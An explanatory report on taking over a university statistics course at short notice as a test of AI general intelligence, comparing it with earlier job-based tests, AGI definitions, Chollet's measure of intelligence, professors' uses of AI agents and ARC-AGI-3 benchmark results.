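# Could an AI take over a professor's course on short notice? A test of general intelligence

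## The scenario and what it is meant to test

Taking over a professor's course on short notice is one possible test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including ones the system did not prepare for. In the scenario, a professor drops out just before term, and the university asks an AI agent to run the whole course. An agent is an AI model that can use tools such as email, files and a browser, and that takes many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Would the agent succeed, and would success be evidence of general intelligence?

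The first published statement of the scenario has not been found, but some earlier pieces describe similar ones. The Teaching Professor's *The Dead Professor Revisited* describes a 2000 article on how a professor who had died could keep teaching an online course. The videos would keep playing, programmed replies would answer student emails, and grades would still reach the registrar. Only a living professor could then work new information into lectures and exams, talk with students face to face or answer an unusual email, but the later piece suggests that AI might now do these things too. In *The mechanical professor*, written within about a week of ChatGPT's public release, Ethan Mollick tried to see how much of his own work the chatbot could do. A linguistics professor's blog post, *Could AI do a professor's job?* (2025), considers whether an AI working autonomously could replace a professor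 outright.

None of these includes short notice, the condition that separates this scenario from the broader question of whether AI can teach. Andrew Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", from *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, is closer in that respect because the judge can design any task and keeps it secret beforehand.

### The standard case

The standard case fills in the details of the scenario. On a Friday, an agent receives a 15-week, second-year university statistics course with 40 students. The first class is on Monday. The agent has last year's syllabus and slides, the course website and an email account, and it can speak in video calls. It may ask the head of department questions for one hour a week. Its developers are not allowed to tune it for the course. These details are specific to this report and do not come from a published test. A different subject or class size would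 work as well, though the results might differ.

"Short notice" here means that the developers have too little time to train or adapt the agent to this particular course, so such tuning is banned. The agent may use the weekend in any way, including reading the slides, drafting a timetable or writing to the students. Without the ban, a company could spend a year building a product for second-year statistics, and a good result would mostly show how capable the company's engineers were.

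The scenario includes a weekly hour with the head of department because any newcomer would need it, for instance to learn the late-work policy. These hours are for questions and total at most 15 over the term. An intervention is any act by a human that corrects, completes or replaces the agent's work during the course, such as the head rewriting a faulty exam or finishing the marking. The baseline is a human substitute, a qualified colleague who gets the same course with the same notice. This matters because the colleague's term would not go perfectly either. She would reuse most of last year's slides and probably be a week behind by the middle of the term.

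The agent has six duties:

- Plan the term: order the topics, fix the dates of assessments and decide what to drop from last year's version.
- Lecture: explain the material live, at a pace that second-year students can follow.
- Lead discussion: get students to talk, and make use of what they say.
- Answer questions in class, by email and on the course website.
- Set and mark work: write assignments and exams, give feedback and arrive at grades that will survive a complaint.
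- Handle exceptions, such as a request for an extension, a suspicion of copying, a video link that fails or an error in last year's answer key.

*Could AI do a professor's job?* divides the job into teaching, research and "service" (mostly committee work), and the standard case covers only teaching. According to the post, lecturing is only the final tenth of teaching, after course design, grading and mentoring. Mentoring, which in the post includes panicked midnight emails and students in tears, is not listed separately above, but the agent would still encounter it as questions and exceptions.

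A human substitute would need about 10 hours a week for all this, or 150 hours over the term, though these figures are assumed rather than measured. They suggest that the blogger's tenth is a figure of speech, since one hour a week is less than most courses spend in class. The workload would also vary from week to week. At ten minutes a script, marking one assignment from 40 students takes nearly seven hours, on top of that week's other work. The total is still useful because researchers often measure agents by how long a task would take a skilled human.

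### Online and in the lecture hall

The standard case takes place online. In a lecture hall, the agent would also need a body that could write on a board, notice a raised hand in the back row, and hand out and collect exam papers. A lecture-hall version therefore tests robotics too, and an agent could fail it because of a clumsy gripper.

Researchers disagree about whether such a failure should count against general intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, list motor control among the abilities they want to assess, alongside computer control and tool use. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its actuators or sensors. The online version avoids this dispute and loses fairly little, since universities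 already run ordinary courses by video call and all six duties exist there.

### Why a course, and what it demands

The scenario is appealing partly because it tests something ordinary academics can do. Departments do lose lecturers in the week before term, and a competent colleague can usually take over. Many other proposed signs of advanced AI, such as proving an open conjecture, are things almost no human can do. An agent that could not take over a course would lack some ability that working academics have, however well it did on exams.

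The scenario is also appealing as a test because no single skill is enough to run a course. An agent could explain confidence intervals well and still run the course badly because it forgot which students had extensions. Burnell and colleagues argue more generally that a system with a significant weakness in even one major mental faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They admit that the evidence linking each faculty to practical performance is still missing. They also treat tests of separate abilities and end-to-end trials of a whole job as complementary, since the separate tests can help explain why a system failed.

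ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that real-world tasks require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. ARC-AGI-3 uses abstract games to test these abilities in isolation. Teaching a course also requires knowing the subject and working with 40 people who have their own reasons for being there. Three of the abilities needed to teach a course must be defined separately, because they work on different timescales and an agent could have one without the others.

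Planning is choosing a sequence of actions before acting. In the standard case, the plan covers the term's topics, classes and assessments. An agent that schedules hypothesis testing for week 4 and sampling distributions for week 6 has planned badly, because students need to understand sampling distributions before they can understand hypothesis testing.

Adaptation is changing the plan over days or weeks in response to what the agent has learned about the students. Suppose half the class confuses the standard deviation with the standard error on the first assignment. The timetable has no room for another class on the difference, so the agent has to decide what other material the students can do without.

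Improvisation is deciding what to do next within seconds or minutes when events do not fit the plan. For example, a student says that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. This is a natural mistake, two other students agree with it, and the next slide does not address it. The agent can correct the student, ask the class, or abandon the slide and draw a picture, but it has to choose quickly. Burnell and colleagues treat speed of response as a separate thing to measure for a similar reason, since a correct answer is sometimes useless if it comes late.

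### Definitions of general intelligence

Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that rival the human brain and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 for the title of a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book added the ability to learn to solve problems that the systems did not know about when they were created. Taking over a professor's course on short notice fits both descriptions, because the AI would have to do a person's job and learn to solve problems it did not know about beforehand.

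Psychologists had a technical meaning for "general intelligence" long before that. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the statistical factor behind that tendency is called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated AGI without reference to this literature. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts their definitions by what each one measures, such as performance on tasks, substitution for paid labour, a profile of mental abilities or efficiency in acquiring skills. Because these are different quantities, the same system can be an AGI by one definition and not by another. In the paper's worked example, a claim that AGI had already arrived passed only under a definition based on performance. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the example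 is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

Three approaches matter most for the course.

The broadest is coverage, which means that a system has general intelligence if it can do the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can. Burnell and colleagues divide that range into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks (perception, generation of output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions), and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Planning falls under executive functions, together with cognitive flexibility. To score a system, evaluators would give it many unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The paper contains only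 hypothetical profiles, with no scores for real systems. Most adults in such a sample could not take over the statistics course in the standard case, so a system could score above the median on all ten faculties and still be unable to take over on Monday.

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this with a battery of tests based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The battery covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. The right-hand column below relates each ability to the standard case and is not part of their scoring.

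| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where the course needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Examples from medicine, economics or sport |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Emails, handouts, written feedback |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | The content of the course |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Working out what a student has misunderstood |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Following a discussion among several speakers |
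| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Knowing in week 12 what happened in week 3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Recalling facts without inventing any |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Reading graphs and handwritten answers |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Listening and speaking in the video call |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Replying while the question is still live |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

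As of August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still gave scores for only these two models. Newer models are stronger, so the table describes AI in 2025 and is a poor guide to what an agent could do now. It is more useful for identifying which parts of the job are hard. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, including probability, which suggests that the subject matter is the easy part of teaching a statistics course.

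The score of zero for long-term memory storage is the most relevant to a 15-week job. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja (who also co-authored the definition) and Hiscott (2025) explain that a model stops learning once its training ends and starts every new session with a kind of amnesia. Developers work around this by feeding the model long records of earlier events. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. It is not obvious that the standard case is such a task, since human lecturers are also free to consult gradebooks and old email. Burnell and colleagues would let the human sample use the same tools as the AI, which seems the fairer rule for this kind of test.

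The battery also tests planning and adaptation, but in a narrower sense. A planning task might be to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip with limited flights. In the adaptation task, the model must infer an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt. Each ability is worth 1% of the total score, and GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not the one for adaptation. Neither result helps much in predicting whether a model would notice that a class was lost and replan the next three weeks of the course.

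Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% in total with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. The total uses equal weights, but other weights would also be reasonable. A department looking for a substitute would presumably care more about memory than about musical judgment, which is also in the battery.

The remaining approach follows the AI researcher François Chollet in defining intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skill at unfamiliar tasks. The standard case is an awkward test by this definition, because introductory statistics is among the most thoroughly documented subjects, and a model that has absorbed thousands of lectures on it may have little left to learn. The model would still be unfamiliar with the 40 students, the department's rules, and whatever goes wrong in week 7.

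## Earlier tests that ask a machine to do a job

Researchers have proposed tests of machine intelligence since 1950, gradually moving from tests of conversation to tests that ask a machine to do a job. Researchers proposed most of these tests because they were dissatisfied with an earlier one. The professor scenario uses some of their solutions and has some of the same problems.

### From conversation to employment

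In Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, an interrogator questions a person and a computer by text without seeing either, and the computer tries to pass as the person. The computer wins if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. According to Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon*, Turing intended the game as a philosophical examination of whether machines can think, and others later turned it into a threshold for calling a machine intelligent.

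The game is a poor threshold because it rewards deception. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a computer gives itself away if it honestly answers the question "Do you have feelings?" In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges, who had only a few minutes, by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old boy from Odessa. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the bot how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and changed the subject.

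The Loebner Prize, an annual competition that ran a version of the game, had similar trouble. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected the top award of $100,000 to require fooling half the judges over 30 minutes of free conversation, with sound and pictures as well as text. Andrew Ng writes in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* that, in practice, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that this perhaps mattered more than intelligence.

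Better judges would fix some of this, but not the problem Steve Newman raises in *Beyond the Turing Test*, which he wrote when GPT-4 was new. Strangers in a short chat can only ask questions that need little context. They cannot ask, to use Newman's example, how a company should change its product plan after a competitor's announcement yesterday. In the statistics course, the equivalent might be whether to give a student a third extension. Any chatbot can write a sensible paragraph about extensions, but the right answer depends on why the student needed the first two and what the agent has told the other 39 students. Newman also finds a longer chat unsatisfactory, because the computer would still have to act human as well as intelligent.

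In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in place of the pretence in Turing's game. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably, so the result is a score rather than a yes or no. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor, but no teacher. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports that critics thought Turing's test too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world, a complaint that the manual jobs in Nilsson's test address.

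Nilsson expected colleagues to object that they would never automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what else they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all these jobs. As MIRI notes, he did relax the test by requiring only that a job could be automated, whether or not anyone did so, because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway.

Nilsson also wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopt this as a goal for the field in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Requiring general-purpose systems prevents companies from passing the employment test with thousands of separate programs, none of which could do another's job. The ban on tuning in the standard case has the same purpose.

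The employment test leaves open how long a machine has to hold each job and who decides what is acceptable. MIRI suggests a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. That would be practical, but it would lose much of the advantage of Nilsson's test, because an exam is short and someone else has already chosen the questions. Some people, for example, pass teaching exams and then lose control of a class.

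### The robot student

Ben Goertzel's "robot college student" test has the AI take courses rather than teach them, as in the professor scenario. In the 2012 version that MIRI quotes, a robot enrols at a human university, attends classes as the other students do and gets its degree. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, specify that the university judges the robot exactly as it would judge a human. Scoring therefore needs few extra resources, since universities already employ the judges. A degree also takes years, so the robot could not earn one with a few minutes of evasive answers. *Paper Summary: AGI Preschool* describes the student test as a way to block the loopholes that tricks like Goostman's exploit. Goertzel's earlier proposal, "Online School Tests" (2008), would measure how well an AI succeeds in existing online education,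 so the AI would not need a body.

Taking a course is easier for a language model than teaching one, because someone else has chosen the topics, set the deadlines and written the exam. Newman observes that five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said that a top mark in AP Biology, an exam for US high-school students, took substantial reasoning. GPT-4 appeared to manage it with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. A professor has to answer questions too, but much of the job involves decisions that have no answer key and aren't covered in the textbook, such as which topic to drop when the class is a week behind.

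The degree has a clear advantage over the course as a test because it contains dozens of courses. Goertzel and Wigmore wanted to explain why researchers could broadly accept tests for finished AGI, such as a degree, but disagreed about every test of partial progress. Their tests of partial progress included making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story and learning an arbitrary video game. For each one, some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others thought a narrow program probably could.

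Their explanation is that general intelligence may need many components working together. If it needs ten, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and a simpler program designed for any single test would beat it on that test. Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved nothing, and the success of general-purpose language models on many different tests has since made the strong version of the idea look doubtful. Still, a single statistics course is closer to making coffee than to earning a degree, and a determined company might build a narrow program that passes it.

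### Jobs that last days, months or years

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that "stupid chat bots" had done well at Turing's game and proposes two jobs to replace it. One is elder care work, in which a robot looks after an ageing man in his own home for ten or twenty years. The robot starts with general knowledge about homes and families and has to learn this particular household. It must tell relatives from delivery drivers and keep understanding the man as he begins to forget nouns. In one of Brooks's cases, the robot notices that the man has wet his pyjamas, and the man asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expects a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh the reasons for and against telling them and explain its decision.

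Brooks's other job, services logistics planner, doesn't require a body. The planner designs a hospital dialysis ward, including its layout, equipment, staffing and movement of patients. Nobody tells it that people in waiting rooms get bored, or that on a bad travel day several patients will arrive late for treatment they cannot miss. It also has to defend the design to an insurer and resist cuts to the parts that matter most. Brooks stipulates that this is the first dialysis ward anyone has designed, so that developers cannot train the planner on thousands of existing ones.

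A reader of the essay objected that people usually do badly on their first attempt and improve later, so a planner that succeeded on its first try would be superhuman. The standard case avoids this problem by comparing the agent with a human substitute who also has only a weekend to prepare.

Brooks offers no simple metric for either job. He compares them to a PhD, which requires more than passing a single multiple-choice test, and says evaluators would have to keep challenging the systems over many years. This is thorough, but a system might be obsolete long before the evaluation ended.

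Newman's criterion, whether an AI can hold down a job, is similar and quicker to apply. He defines human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers would stop paying people to do it. An AI should therefore be compared with people who do the task for a living, who are usually better at it than the average person. Counting lost jobs would be a slow way to apply the criterion, since regulation and habit can keep people employed long after a machine could replace them. Interviews would be quicker, but interviewers mostly ask questions that require little context, and Newman repeats Brooks's warning that people badly misjudge an AI's competence from one strong performance.

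Newman therefore suggests trial projects. Testers would give the AI a representative piece of work that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer, and that depends on the kind of background an employee picks up on the job. For a software project, they would grade how well the program meets its requirements and how efficient, elegant and easy to maintain it is. Newman does not see how to design a self-contained project for jobs that involve a lot of interaction with customers or co-workers. Teaching is one of those jobs. The standard case avoids this problem by using a whole course with its students, but this makes 40 people's grades depend on an experiment.

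Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money* describes the "Modern Turing Test" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI must autonomously turn $100,000 into $1 million. Suleyman says he wants to know whether a machine can have a meaningful impact on the world, and leaves aside whether it is intelligent "as such". The test needs almost no grading, because anyone can read the result off a bank statement, but the result does not separate skill from luck. An agent that staked the whole sum on a fair bet at nine to one would pass one time in ten. The course has no measure as convenient as a bank balance. Average marks come closest, but the agent awards them itself.

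Ng's Turing-AGI Test, from January 2026, draws on most of these proposals. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and gives feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Judging the AI on its work removes the reward for deception. The task is kept secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to benchmarks with published questions.

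Ng also wants to reduce the hype about AGI. He thinks businesses have lowered the standard for AGI to make it sound close, and he would welcome a competition that every system failed. His is still the earlier test most similar to the standard case. A judge willing to wait 15 weeks could set the statistics course as a Turing-AGI Test with few changes.

### Why the task should be a surprise

In *General intelligence test*, Stuart Armstrong gives a more general argument for secrecy. No algorithm can do well in every possible environment, so he defines a general intelligence as one that does not behave stupidly in an environment that is new to it. Testers cannot try every environment, but they can keep their choice secret from the system's builders, because anyone who has the questions in advance can write a program that answers them.

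Turing's game seemed to avoid this problem because the number of possible conversations is enormous. Armstrong suspected that the number might still be too small, given all the conversations on the internet and some reasonably clever algorithms. He therefore wanted judges to choose tasks from all of real-world problem solving, without announcing their choice, and even to change the rules or cheat. By his argument, a test is informative because of the range of tasks the judge could have set, of which the actual task is only a sample.

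Commenters replied that "stupidly" has no clear definition, and that people also fail in unfamiliar settings, even ordinary ones such as looking for a typo in an HTML file. Armstrong grants that humans are stupid in many domains and treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. That weakens his definition but does not affect the point about secrecy. Driverless cars illustrate that point well. MIRI remarks that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, but that Google made the task easier by first mapping almost every road in the country in high precision.

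The professor scenario only partly meets Armstrong's condition. Developers cannot tune the agent to the particular course, but they know that the job will be teaching, and they could spend years training the agent on simulated classes before the Friday when the professor drops out. The subject would also be familiar. Goertzel (2023) argues in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that the language models of that time were "closed-scope" systems, limited to kinds of task that already appear on the internet, and that this range is wide enough to make them look general. Lectures on confidence intervals are well within that range. A department could make the test less predictable by drawing the course at random from the university's catalogue, but the job would still be teaching.

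### How the course compares

Some authors don't specify every feature in the table below, so some entries are inferences from the kind of work involved. The entries for ease of scoring are rough judgments.

| Test | Length | Known in advance | Dependence on other people | Body needed | Ease of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Minutes | The format, but not the questions | A judge and a human rival | No | Easy |
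| Employment test | Not fixed | The list of jobs | Varies by job | For many jobs | Hard, unless exams stand in for the jobs |
| Robot college student | Years | The curriculum, but not the exams | Teachers and classmates | Yes, except in an online version | Easy, since the university does it |
| Elder care worker | 10 to 20 years | The job, but not the household | Very high | Yes | Hard |
| Services logistics planner | One large project, with years of evaluation | The kind of work, but not the site | Clients, staff and insurers | No | Hard |
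| Trial project | Hours, days or longer | Up to the tester | Low | Not for office work | Moderate |
| Million-dollar test | Long enough to make the money | Everything | Depends on the business | No | Very easy |
| Turing-AGI Test | Several days | Nothing about the task | Depends on the task | No | Moderate |
| Standard case | 15 weeks | The job, with the course revealed on Friday | 40 students and a head of department | No | Hard |

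The course differs from the earlier tests mainly by involving a live group. The elder care worker deals with a family, and the call-centre operator with one caller at a time. The agent in the standard case has to keep 40 people moving through the same material at once, even when some are lost and others are bored. If it stops to help the lost ones, the bored ones may turn off their cameras.

The professor's replacement also gets only a weekend to prepare for a job that lasts 15 weeks, whereas Ng's test subject gets a training period for a job that lasts days. Combining a long job with little preparation is useful because early mistakes have time to cause later ones. For example, a poor topic order in week 1 might not do visible damage until week 6.

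Adams and colleagues list features that an environment should have to weed out narrow AI. These include other agents who affect the outcome, regularities on several timescales, novel tasks and a long existence for the system being tested. They note that finding a task with all the listed features is itself a challenge. The course does well on other agents and timescales, reasonably well on duration and worse on novelty.

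The course tests the agent in only one domain. Nilsson would count it as part of one job among thousands, and Ng's judge could assign bookkeeping or travel planning after the call-centre work. Giving the agent a history course the next term would help a little, but most of the duties would stay the same. In January 2015, some 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, to discuss a replacement for Turing's game. Scientific American reports that they settled on a competition with several events because no single test measures intelligence, just as none measures athletic ability. The statistics course would make a good, though slow, event in such a competition.

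## Taking over a course in three days

In the standard case, the agent receives the statistics course on Friday and teaches its first class on Monday. Reading the materials is probably the easiest part. If the syllabus, slides and course website total 100,000 words, a colleague needs most of a working day to read them, while a current AI model needs minutes. The agent will have more trouble learning what the files leave out.

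### From Friday to Monday

On Friday evening the agent has to work out what the course is for and how hard it should be. Syllabuses are often vague about this ("an introduction to statistical inference"). The agent can learn more from whether last year's slides derive the formulas or only state them, and from how much algebra the assignments require.

The agent can then check the files against each other. Suppose the midterm counts for 30% of the grade in the syllabus and 25% on the website, and the syllabus lists logistic regression but no slides cover it. A language model can easily find such mismatches, but explaining them is harder. If the professor dropped logistic regression because the class fell behind, the agent should probably put it back. If another course now teaches it, the agent can use that week for something else.

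On Saturday, the agent asks the head of department questions. The head gives it one hour a week, which is enough for about 12 questions at five minutes each. A question is worth asking if a wrong guess would do damage that is hard to undo and the head is likely to know the answer. The agent should therefore ask about the grade weights, because students will complain if the weights change after the first class, and whether the third-year courses assume logistic regression. It should not ask for the best example for explaining variance, since a bad example wastes ten minutes and the agent can try another one on Wednesday.

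By Sunday night the agent needs a term plan with firm exam dates and grade weights, because students will ask about them on Monday. The second half of the term can stay rough, since the agent has not met the 40 students and last year's files describe a different class. For the first week it needs slides, a welcome email, a working video link and perhaps a short ungraded quiz on first-year material, from which it would probably learn more about this class than from another evening with the slides.

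### What only the professor knew

Professors keep much of a course in their heads. For example, students may get one exercise wrong every year because its wording suggests the wrong test, yet the file looks like any other exercise. The professor might have posted a late extension or written a solution three times as long as the others, and a careful agent could guess from this that something had gone wrong. But if the professor fixed the problem each year by talking the class through it, there may be no record of it.

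Duncan Carlsmith, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used an AI agent to add optional computing quizzes to his course, a project he describes in *Hey AI, add computation to my modern physics course. Thanks*. He wanted unattempted quizzes to count as zero. Canvas, the software that runs the course website, has a single setting for this, but it applies to the whole course. Because of an earlier mix-up, students had taken different versions of Exam 1, and the setting would have given each student a zero for the version they did not take.

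A stranger opening the gradebook would have seen blanks in the exam columns and had to guess why they were there. Carlsmith knew why, so he avoided the setting and made zero the default grade for each quiz separately. A stranger could easily have used the simpler setting and damaged grades unrelated to the quizzes.

The human substitute would miss some of this too, but she works in the same department and may have heard the professor complain about the bad exercise over lunch. Testers could allow that advantage, since universities do choose substitutes who know the department. If they wanted to compare how well the AI and the human learn from the same information, they could recruit the substitute from another university.

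### Course materials that professors have made with AI

Carlsmith's project also shows how much preparation an agent can do. The agent was Claude, Anthropic's model, connected to a browser, Carlsmith's files and the computing software MATLAB. It read the syllabus, searched more than 150 teaching scripts he had already published, and proposed 38 of them for the course. Carlsmith approved 14. For each one, Claude ran the main calculations to get correct answers, wrote a quiz with multiple-choice and essay questions, and put the quiz on the course website. All 14 quizzes took one working session, and Carlsmith says no questions needed rewriting. Thirty of his 75 students took part and made about 75 submissions in total.

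The one serious error came from a quirk of Canvas that left quizzes worth zero points in the gradebook, although each quiz page showed the correct 13, so students' percentages were wrong. A substitute working alone would have had to notice this before the students did.

Carlsmith made the decisions that required knowing the course. He did not want to give up any lectures, demonstrations or homework, so he made the new work optional and capped it at 5% of the grade. He had also spent years writing the scripts. The project is therefore good evidence that an agent can quickly turn an expert's materials into coursework, but weaker evidence that it can decide what a course needs.

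The division of labour was similar at UCLA, where Zrinka Stahuljak prepared a literature course with a tool called Kudu. According to Engadget's *AI's next job?*, Kudu makes a textbook, assignments and resources for teaching assistants from the professor's own slides, videos and notes, and the professor can edit the results. UCLA says this should take the professor no more than 20 hours. That is very little time for a textbook, but in the standard case the professor is not available at all. The article was published before the course ran, so it has no evidence about how much the students learned.

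The College Fix's *Penn professor uses AI to generate sociology module* (2026) reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Claude for a plan to study the sociologist Erving Goffman. The 12 hours in the story are the study time, not the time Claude took to write the plan. Fernández-Villaverde thought that a sociology professor at the 90th percentile could not have written a better one. However, he was judging a plan outside his own field, and he was its only student.

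In the Penn case, no professor of the subject guided Claude or corrected its plan, and in this one way it resembles the standard case more than the others do. Carlsmith and Stahuljak gave both guidance and corrections, and their students had a professor throughout, unlike students in courses led by AI.

### Why short notice matters

The standard case bans tuning the agent for the course, although a tuned agent would probably teach better. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a reason for such a ban. He distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires that skill, and argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Skill is better evidence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and could presumably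 have learned other things the same way.

Chollet turns this into a formula. In words, it is roughly:

> intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version also gives each task a weight for how much it matters. The terms have specific meanings:

- Skill is how well the system does the task after it has finished learning.
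- Prior knowledge is the share of a solution that the system already had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing.
- Difficulty of generalising is how much the simplest solution that worked in practice must still change to work in the real task, given what the system started with.

Chollet defines all of these except skill by the length of the shortest computer program that would perform the task. If an agent started with 90% of the information in such a program, its prior knowledge would be 0.9. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly for a real course, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

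In this hypothetical example, two agents teach the statistics course equally well. One company spent months tuning its agent for the course, and the other did not. The numbers below are invented.

| Agent | Skill | Difficulty of generalising | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the course | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Not tuned | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

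Students might not be able to tell the two agents apart, but the untuned one scores nearly four times as high. Tuning lowers the other agent's score in two ways, by adding prior knowledge and by leaving less for the agent to work out for itself. The untuned agent still has a lot of prior knowledge because its general training included plenty of statistics, and so does the human substitute, who has a statistics degree.

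Chollet would compare systems only at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. Otherwise, an agent that learned to teach the course badly in an hour might seem to have beaten a colleague who took a weekend to learn to teach it well. He also argues that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire a broad range of skills, and one statistics course is too narrow for that.

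*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he grants that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A department that only wanted its statistics course taught well would have no reason to avoid the tuned agent.

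### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Chollet also co-founded ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 games are a current attempt to measure this kind of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player cannot rely on general knowledge. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

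To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI takes, then squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking does not count as an action. The score is a crude version of Chollet's idea, with actions standing in for experience.

When the games came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.5%. The foundation also tried harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's inputs, memory and available actions. It hired researchers to build them with a few of the public games in mind. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

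The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger reasoning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. This pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, but it does not prove that Anthropic did this.

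OpenAI objected that ARC Prize's official harness had handicapped its model by discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material when the record gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new score of 38.3%. Tripling to that score implies a starting point of about 13%, so OpenAI's score and the official 7.8% may not be directly comparable. Chollet responded that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark.

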